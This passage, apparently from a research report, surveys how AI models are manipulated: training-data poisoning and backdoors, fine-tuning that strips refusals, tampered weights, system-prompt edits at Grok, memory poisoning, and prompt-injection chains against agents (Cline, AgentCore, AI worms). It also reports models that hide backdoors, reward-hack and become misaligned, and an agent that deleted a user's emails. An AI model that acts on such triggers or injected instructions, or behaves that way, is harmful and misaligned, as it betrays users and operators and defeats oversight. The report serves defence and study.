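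A plausible reason for the result is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it makes the poison rarer but does little to weaken the learned association between the trigger and the gibberish. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, both with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference with Llama, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned text but doesn't require more of it.

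The experiment tested an easy case, however. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which does little beyond denying service, and its trigger was a fixed phrase, about the simplest kind there is. A backdoor that produces a more complicated action or responds to a subtler cue may need more poisoned documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading models. The number of documents needed was constant across a twentyfold range of training data, but may not stay constant across the next hundredfold. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pre-trained models through realistic safety training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from end to end.

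Larger models are not always easier to poison. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compared several methods using the same proportion of poisoned data. The simplest method worked reliably only in the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, and did markedly worse at 1.5 billion.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A pre-trained model goes through fine-tuning and preference training before anyone uses it, and either could erase a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors may survive this training. Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave a later year. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training,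 in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors survived, more often in larger models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, with full control of the fine-tuning. Their result shows a weakness in safety training, but it doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant such a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to an outsider's attack by planting backdoors through pre-training data. One that made the model produce nonsense survived both fine-tuning and DPO. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the larger ones saw less text for their size than developers would normally use.

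Hu and colleagues published the most complete test so far in October 2026. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One version of the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. On 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, the largest model's agent took the malicious action at least once in 32 tries. For the two smaller models, the figures were 51.9% and 13.1%. The agents almost never took the action without the trigger, and they performed about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

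The attack succeeds much less often under conditions less favourable to the attacker. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, and the agent took the malicious action on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries per prompt. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

 

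The poisoned text thus had only a slight effect on a finished agent, although roughly the same amount reliably made a freshly pre-trained model produce gibberish. The difference could be due to the harder behaviour, the extra training or the type of trigger, and the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

In two other studies from 2026, clean training removed much more of the backdoor's effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, began with coding models that had a backdoor that always succeeded in making them send credentials to an attacker. Fine-tuning on clean coding tasks cut its success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%. Sanderson and colleagues planted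 a backdoor during fine-tuning, and clean preference training then reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

The difference may come from what the later training rewarded. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and their preference data favoured harmless answers, so the training worked directly against the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded solving coding tasks, and a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger doesn't interfere with that. This explanation can't be complete, because the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* also rewarded good behaviour and failed to remove the backdoor.

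A success rate near zero doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in fine-tuning and then 1% of the comparisons in DPO, and the backdoor worked almost every time. With a reward model, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded. A developer who checked each dataset separately could have judged both attacks negligible.

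Poison aimed at a topic appears to fade more than backdoors do. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival companies, then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model did so 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean one. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the gap fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points. The larger model therefore lost more of the slant, whereas Hu and colleagues found that backdoors persisted better in larger models. Perhaps clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers all ordinary questions, including those about the two companies, but doesn't change its response to a trigger that is absent from the clean data. These models are tiny, though, and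 the studies differ in both the kind of poison and the kind of training.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can strengthen a poison, whereas all the work above treats it as weakening the poison or, at worst, having no effect. In their main experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had produced without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the chosen name, and never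 otherwise.

The copy could pick up German from numbers through subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output acquires some of the other model's traits, provided both started from the same weights. Surprisingly, the clean lists were necessary. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the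 fraction of the trait that appears when the prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the original model resists linking the trait to the task (a) or to the trigger (c). With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, and rises to about 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of the results to the measured 0% and 72% is not a test of the theory.

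The effect also occurs without subliminal learning, and with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on examples of reward hacking, where an answer meets the grading criterion without properly doing the task. Each example included an instruction that asked for reward hacking. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned. The rate was 6.7% after training only on these examples, and 15.7% when they made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was normal answers under a normal instruction.

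The language experiments covered two small open models, mostly used a light form of fine-tuning, and always used poison that the researchers had made. None involved pre-training. The clean data also had to resemble the poison, and replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German. The attack needed a few hundred poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. Within those limits, the finding undermines the precaution of training a small model on a suspicious batch of data to see whether anything goes wrong. A batch that looks harmless by itself may plant a backdoor once the developer mixes it with good data of the same kind. Inspecting the examples is not a complete safeguard either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

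## Direct control over the model's behaviour

An adversary with direct control changes the model's weights, standing instructions or stored notes, or takes over the account of someone whose instructions the system already follows. Unlike poisoning training data, this doesn't depend on a developer collecting the data or on its effect surviving later training. Getting the necessary access can be as easy as a free download or as hard as breaking into a guarded company.

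### Training the refusals away

Further fine-tuning can reverse the training that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Both use the same procedure, in which software compares the model's output with example answers and adjusts the weights slightly to make those answers more probable. A model fine-tuned on examples of compliance with harmful requests therefore learns to comply with them.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though by less. The firm with the email assistant could therefore damage its model's safeguards by training it on old letters, even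 with no adversary involved.

One likely reason fine-tuning can undo safety training is that the training is shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a model either starts to refuse or doesn't. If the answer opens by complying, the rest tends to continue much as it would have before safety training, so an attacker's fine-tuning only has to change the opening.

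Fine-tuning has also become cheap. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the altered model uses

W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards withstand tampering, lists LoRA among the methods that make such changes accessible. It also includes attacks that need no fine-tuning. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern in the numbers the models compute as they process text. Editing the weights to remove that pattern stopped most refusals.

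Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training examples don't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Companies that sell fine-tuning screen customers' data for harmful content, but this screening may miss examples that contain only flawed code. *TamperBench* also covers data that adversaries craft to make a model harmful without triggering the provider's moderation. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which compares techniques for removing and restoring safety training, concludes that breaking the safeguards is trivial. It also cites the finding that malicious examples in one language can compromise a multilingual model in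 others.

Several groups have tried to build open models that resist harmful fine-tuning, for example by training a model to lose its general abilities when fine-tuned on harmful data. The results so far are poor. Qi and colleagues found in late 2024 that small changes to the attacker's set-up could defeat defences that had looked durable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that newer defences are also vulnerable to simple attacks.

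The provider of a closed model keeps some control over an altered copy, which runs on the provider's computers. The provider can inspect the training data, monitor how the customer uses the copy, and delete the copy. It can do none of this when an attacker runs an altered open model on their own machine.

### Altered models passed to others

The makers of many altered models on public sites advertise them as uncensored, so their users get what they wanted. But someone who installs an altered model believing it is the original does not get the model they wanted.

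In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security used *PoisonGPT* to demonstrate how an attacker could tamper with a model directly. It edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark, so a firm that tested it before use would probably not have noticed the change. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the same way, without getting poisoned text into the training data.

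An attacker who broke into a model-hosting site could replace a model under its real name instead of uploading a lookalike. In July 2026 an intruder reached part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had replaced the weights of a popular model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have received the altered copy.

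There is little evidence of real harm from altered model behaviour. Criminals do upload model files that contain ordinary malware, and the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 such models in 2024, but these attack the computer that opens the file and do not need to change what the model writes. The lack of known cases of altered behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because a firm would struggle to recognise one. Checking a file's digital fingerprint can confirm that it is the file the publisher released, but the firm still has to trust the publisher.

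### The system prompt: Grok in May 2025

One edit to a chatbot's system prompt can change the whole service at once. The best-known case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a reply about the alleged genocide and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

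xAI gave its explanation late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. The company did have a review process for changes to the prompt. According to the part of the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), whoever made this change had circumvented it.

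xAI did not name anyone in its statement, but it promised new checks on its employees' ability to modify the prompt, which suggests that an insider made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier incident in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making an unapproved change to the prompt.

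Almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI, which had an obvious reason to blame a rogue act rather than a decision of its own. Outsiders could see when the strange replies began and ended, but they could not check who edited the prompt or why.

An operator's own edit can have a similar effect. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025 so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users accused the chatbot of a rightward tilt. The technique hardly differs from the change in May, but xAI intended this edit, so it isn't adversarial manipulation in the sense used here.

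The May edit was also clumsy, because a chatbot that brings up South Africa when someone asks about baseball soon attracts attention. An instruction to favour one bank in answers about mortgages might have gone unnoticed for months. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and setting up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Anyone can now read the prompts, but readers still have to trust that the published versions are the ones in use.

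### Saved notes and configuration files

A note in an assistant's memory affects only one user or team, but planting it requires far less access than changing a system prompt. In February, Microsoft (2026) described how ordinary companies were trying to plant such notes, a practice it named AI Recommendation Poisoning.

The companies put a button on their web pages that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already in the input box. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Because the prompt comes from the user's account, the assistant may store the instruction as the user's own preference. If an employee clicked a supplier's button in March and asked in May which supplier to choose, the assistant could recommend that supplier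 because of the stored instruction.

Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One of the companies was a security vendor. All were real businesses, with no sign of criminal groups. The most aggressive requests were attempts to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free software produces the buttons, and its makers promote it as a way to improve a company's standing with AI models, much as firms have long tried to improve their search rankings.

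These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored a note or how many recommendations changed because of one. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. There is therefore good evidence that companies try this practice, but much less that it works.

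The harm could also go beyond biased shopping advice. Many of the sites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there. Most assistants let users view and delete their saved notes, but users first have to suspect a problem. In June, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that memory makes AI systems more useful but also easier to attack.

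Coding agents read standing instructions, such as which style to follow, from configuration files in a project's folder. Anyone who can edit the project can usually edit these files, and everyone who copies the project also copies the instructions. In March 2025 the firm Pillar Security reported that such a file could contain instructions that human reviewers would not see on screen but that could lead two popular coding assistants to write insecure code.

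Tampering is more serious with configuration files that set permissions, because ordinary software enforces those permissions by blocking or allowing commands. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed that a prompt injection could make Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before running commands. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

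### Stolen access: the Binance theft

An adversary can also take over an account or computer from which the system accepts requests, without changing the model, its instructions or its memory. This may have happened in October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance published its findings on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer and their colleagues did.

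In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. After interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that the security software did not detect.

On 20 October, working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to compromise the machines of the first engineer and a third engineer who also worked on the wallets. The first engineer's machine held a token that gave permission to deploy software. On 29 October, the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own program and ran a malicious script. Within four minutes, five internet-connected wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP.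 Transfers of other currencies continued for almost four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and said that it had since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The published accounts don't identify the tool or the model behind it. They also don't explain why the tool offered a path from one engineer's computer to two others, or how the attackers used it. The attackers might have typed requests as the second engineer, taken credentials that the tool stored, or altered the tool. The rebuilt access controls suggest that the tool had more access than it should have, but a careful company would probably rebuild them after any breach.

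Press reports have filled this gap in different ways. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. But the article's own timeline says only that the tool helped them control two developers' systems, and that they used stolen credentials and a script to complete the attack nine days later. Landymore (2026) goes further in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means letting an AI model write software with little checking of the result. Binance's timeline gives that explanation little support, since the malicious code came from a fake advertisement and a fake employer.

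Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a middle position in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, arguing that the victim's use of AI was new, not the attackers'. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, were familiar, and Segal says none of them required a model. Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, since Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but this reading fits the published timeline well.

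The dispute conflates the tool's role in the attack with the role of AI. The tool clearly mattered to the path the attackers took, because it led them to both of the computers they used in the theft. It is unknown whether it mattered that the tool used AI, since a conventional program for managing employees' computers, with the same permissions, might have served them just as well.

On the public evidence, the theft was an ordinary intrusion that passed through an AI tool, and nobody has shown that the attackers manipulated a model. If they signed in as the engineer and made requests that the tool would fulfil for any engineer, they used the system against Binance's intent, but the text the model received did not mislead it. Rewriting the tool's instructions, or wording requests so that it exceeded the engineer's permissions, would clearly be manipulation. Binance could settle which of these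 happened by publishing the tool's logs.

### How the layers compare

The table separates private copies of a model from copies that reach other people, because different people can notice and reverse the change.

| What the adversary controls | Access needed | How long it lasts | Who can notice | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a private copy | A downloaded open model, or an account with a fine-tuning service | As long as anyone keeps the copy | For a hosted copy, the provider; otherwise probably nobody | The provider can delete a hosted copy; nobody can recall a downloaded one |
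| Weights of a copy that others install | A convincing false name, or a break-in at the site that hosts the model | Until each user replaces the model | A user who checks the file against the original | Each user; the host can only stop new downloads |
| System prompt | Permission to edit it, or a break-in at the operator | Until the operator restores the text (a few hours for Grok) | The operator, and the public if the answers are odd enough | The operator |
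| Memory and configuration files | Often one click by the user for memory; the ability to edit a project for its files | Until someone deletes the entry | The user or the project's reviewers, if they look | The user or the project's maintainers |
| A legitimate user's access | A compromised computer or account | Until the operator cuts off the access | Security staff who spot unusual use | The operator, though not what the system has already done |

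Easy access does not mean that the damage is easy to repair. A planted note takes one click to create and a few more to delete. An open model's weights are just as easy to get, but nobody can undo what a stranger does with them.

### What open weights give away and what they bring

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can decide who fine-tunes it, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these powers. If researchers later find the model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can release a safer version, but every existing copy will still work.

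In return, outsiders can examine the model themselves, and much of the research on manipulation depends on this. Clarke and colleagues needed to train fresh copies of an open model to show that clean data strengthens a poison, and *TamperBench* could not apply most of its attacks to a model that its developer kept private. Researchers can also repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same weights, whereas a company may change or retire a hosted model at any time.

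Open weights also protect their users from some of the attacks above. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers writes its own system prompt, so an employee at the developer can't change it overnight, as someone did with Grok. The firm's mail can also stay on those computers. However, the firm becomes responsible for checking that it has the right copy of the model and for guarding that copy.

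However, inspection has limits because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Researchers with access to every parameter may still miss a backdoor, particularly if the developer has not published the training data.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning how much harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. By that measure, removing refusals from a weak model changes little, because fine-tuning them away mostly exposes abilities the model already has. Removing them matters much more when the model can find serious software flaws or help make a pathogen.

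Before releasing a model's weights, developers can estimate what others could make it do by attacking it themselves. According to *TamperBench*, developers often test safety only on the original model, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result still fell short of o3, a closed model it already sold. That was a reasonable argument for releasing those weights at the time. Developers have to make the case again for each stronger model, and they can't recall weights after release.

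## How the three routes combine

An attacker can combine the three routes so that one makes up for the limits of another. A prompt injection usually affects a single task, and a well-trained model often does not follow it. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Controlling a model's instructions or memory requires access that most outsiders lack. Published work describes several such combinations, and attackers have probably used at least one of them against a real company.

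Combining routes has a cost. If p₁ is the chance that the first step works, p₂ the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on, the chance that the whole chain works is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an attack chains three steps that each succeed independently half the time, the whole chain succeeds one time in eight, and a defender can stop it at any step. Chaining is worthwhile for an attacker when it reaches something that no single step could, such as the computers of thousands of strangers.

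### A backdoor that an input activates

In the simplest combination, poisoned training data plants a backdoor and a later input activates it. Neither does much alone.

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied this combination in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Their attacker is one of the people who compare answers for a developer's preference training. Earlier backdoors in language models had mostly produced one narrow effect, such as a wrong label on a film review. Rando and Tramèr's trigger works like a password, because adding it to any harmful request makes the model comply. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it instead of searching for a jailbreak, and the backdoor can survive even if the developer fixes every known jailbreak.

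The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut its accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The language model was much more resistant, which explains the threshold of about 5% for a working backdoor. The attacker influences the language model only through the reward model's scores and never writes the answers it learns from. Direct preference optimisation has no reward model between the poisoned comparisons and the language model, which may be why Sanderson and colleagues could plant a backdoor with 2%.

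The trigger determines who supplies the input. If the trigger is a secret word, the attacker must type it or plant it in something the model will read. If it is something users write anyway, such as the type of file path that Hu and colleagues used, the victims supply it themselves. The attacker then has one less step, but can't choose when the backdoor acts or against whom, and accidental activations may expose it.

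Finding an unknown trigger is hard even with full access to the model. In a 2024 competition that Rando and others organised, teams received the weights of five models with planted backdoors and searched for the triggers. Some found strings that worked nearly as well as the planted triggers. But the best methods compared the five models with one another, and a firm that has downloaded one suspicious model may have no similar model to compare it with.

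### Poisoned data that makes injections work better

Alignment data, the examples and comparisons used in fine-tuning, can teach a model to ignore instructions in a web page or an email. An attacker who poisons this data can weaken that resistance and make ordinary prompt injections succeed more often.

In *Making LLMs Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Poisoning Alignment* (2024), Zedian Shao and colleagues added examples to the alignment data that taught several models to carry out a second task embedded in their input. The models became considerably more likely to follow injected instructions, but their scores on standard tests of ability stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

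This combination tolerates failure better than a backdoor does, because some injections work even if the poisoning fails. Suppose injections succeed against a clean model with probability p and against a poisoned one with probability p′, and the attacker has a chance r of getting the poison into the model. The overall success rate is

r × p′ + (1 − r) × p

With invented figures of 2% for p, 40% for p′ and 10% for r (the chance of poisoning the model), the attacker's success rate nearly triples, from 2% to 5.8%.

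Shao and colleagues tested injections that replaced one text task with another, such as making a model check a passage for spam instead of summarising it. These tests are a reasonable measure of obedience, but they don't show that a poisoned agent would send money or leak files. The attacker also needs access to alignment data, which few outsiders have. A model that obeys injected instructions in general should also do badly on the injection tests that developers now run before release.

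In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), Yulin Chen and colleagues describe an attack that evades that last means of detection. Their poisoned model follows an injected instruction only when a trigger accompanies it, so it can resist every injection in a developer's test set. With the trigger, the injections overcame the defences they tried, including training the model to rank the operator's instructions above other text. This attack requires more steps than Shao and colleagues' does, since both the poison and the trigger must reach the model, but the injection no longer depends on clever wording.

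### An input that changes later sessions

An injection can also cause a system to save text that it will read later. The fraudster who emails the assistant might get it to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. The note remains even if the employee deletes the email, so the injection needs to succeed only once.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac in September 2024. A malicious web page or document could make ChatGPT store a false memory, which caused the app to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker in every later conversation. OpenAI stopped the leak by blocking the channel that carried the data out, but an untrusted page could still write to the memory.

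In August 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented a similar attack. Its *AgentFlayer* describes a simulation in which researchers who knew only a person's email address hijacked that person's ChatGPT sessions, gained access to Google Drive and manipulated ChatGPT's memory. The planted memories could compromise future sessions, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that research teams published four attacks within ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory.

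The text that alters the memory can also come from a tool. In another demonstration, Zenity connected an agent to a malicious server that offered tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An inspection at installation would have found a harmless tool, because the attacker updated the server only after the agent had begun to use it. A reply from the tool then poisoned the agent's memory, and every later interaction caused damage.

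The effect is wider when many users share one memory. Zhaorun Chen and colleagues showed in *AgentPoison* (2024) that a few malicious records could redirect an agent that looked up past cases before acting, but they assumed that the attacker could write to that memory. Shen Dong and colleagues removed that assumption in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025). Their attacker is an ordinary user whose requests lead the agent to save misleading records of its own work. When another user asks a related question, the agent retrieves these records as examples to follow. This works only if the agent saves its work automatically and users share its records, so a private memory for each user would prevent it.

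A shared store can help an injection spread between organisations. For *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies. When an assistant retrieved a malicious message from its store, the message made the assistant copy it into the reply, which delivered it to the next assistant. They showed this only in a laboratory. A real worm would have to work against different models and settings at each stop, and its chance of getting through several stops would be the product of its success rates at each one.

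### From an agent to the software it helps to build: Cline

An agent with the right permissions can pass a compromise on to people who never use it. Cline makes a coding agent that programmers run in their editor or from the command line. In December 2025 the company began using another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (problem reports) that people file on Cline's public page on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could file an issue, and the agent could run commands while analysing it. A stranger could therefore write an issue title that made the agent run the stranger's commands.

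The sorting agent could only read Cline's code, not change it. But its job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that built Cline's nightly releases. Willison (2026) explains that both jobs used the same key to find their files. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could put altered files in the cache, and the release job, which had the credentials to publish Cline's software, would load them.

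The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this path and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the finding on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry where programmers download many software packages, so the exposed token remained valid. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool.

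The new version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails the same month. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that no malicious code reached anyone. However, whoever held the token could have published almost anything under Cline's name.

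The evidence for the injection is weaker than the evidence for the unauthorised release. An injection is the most likely explanation for the token's theft, but the public record doesn't prove it. The grith.ai blog states as fact that the attacker got the token through an issue title, while Cline describes only what an attacker could have done. According to a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan had tested the method on a copy, so was not the source of the attack on Cline's own page. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test issues, the last on 31 January, from an account whose name closely resembled GitHub's, and attributes them to the attacker. If the token leaked in this way, the thief had it before the vulnerable jobs disappeared on 9 February and waited at least eight days to use it.

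Cline could have stopped the attack by denying the sorting agent the ability to run commands, keeping the release job away from the shared cache, answering Khan's report in January or checking that the old token no longer worked. It has since removed the AI sorting jobs and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Cline described its original setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

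An earlier attack went in the opposite direction, from compromised software to an agent's instructions. In July 2025 an intruder got a change into Amazon Q, a coding assistant that Amazon distributes as a plug-in for a popular editor. *Clean to Factory State* (Doyle, 2025) describes the "unapproved code modification" that Amazon disclosed, which contained a prompt directing the assistant to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. The intruder did not need prompt injection to get in and used the prompt as the payload. Amazon said an error in the added code kept it from running.

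### From one agent to every agent: AgentCore

In October 2026 Zenity's researchers published a chain of attacks on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where companies run AI agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, the chain began with a single prompt to a public-facing agent, which exposed the agent's cloud identity. The researchers used that identity to reach other agents across an entire region, the group of data centres in which a customer runs its services.

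They began with an attack through inputs. They built a simple agent that could send web requests and asked it in chat to collect its own cloud credentials and send them to a server they controlled, which it did. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where an internal service issues temporary credentials for the agent's role, the set of permissions under which it acts. The attack worked because the agent could both query this service and send data outside. The agent's tools could have stopped the attack at this point by blocking requests to the service or allowing connections only to approved addresses.

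This request barely manipulated the model, which used a tool its builder had provided to do what a user asked. The case still counts as adversarial manipulation because no operator intends to let a stranger obtain an agent's credentials. It also shows that resistance to cleverly worded injections is an incomplete defence, since a plain request may be enough if the operator hasn't prohibited an action and the model can't tell that it is dangerous.

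The stolen credentials gave the researchers direct control. They worked from the researchers' own computer with all the permissions of the agent's role, so the agent was no longer needed. AWS's default role also gave access to other agents in the same customer account and region. The researchers could list those agents, download their source code, call internal agents that were never meant to face the public, read private conversations and retrieve keys to connected services. A role that covered only the first agent's own resources would have confined the damage to that agent.

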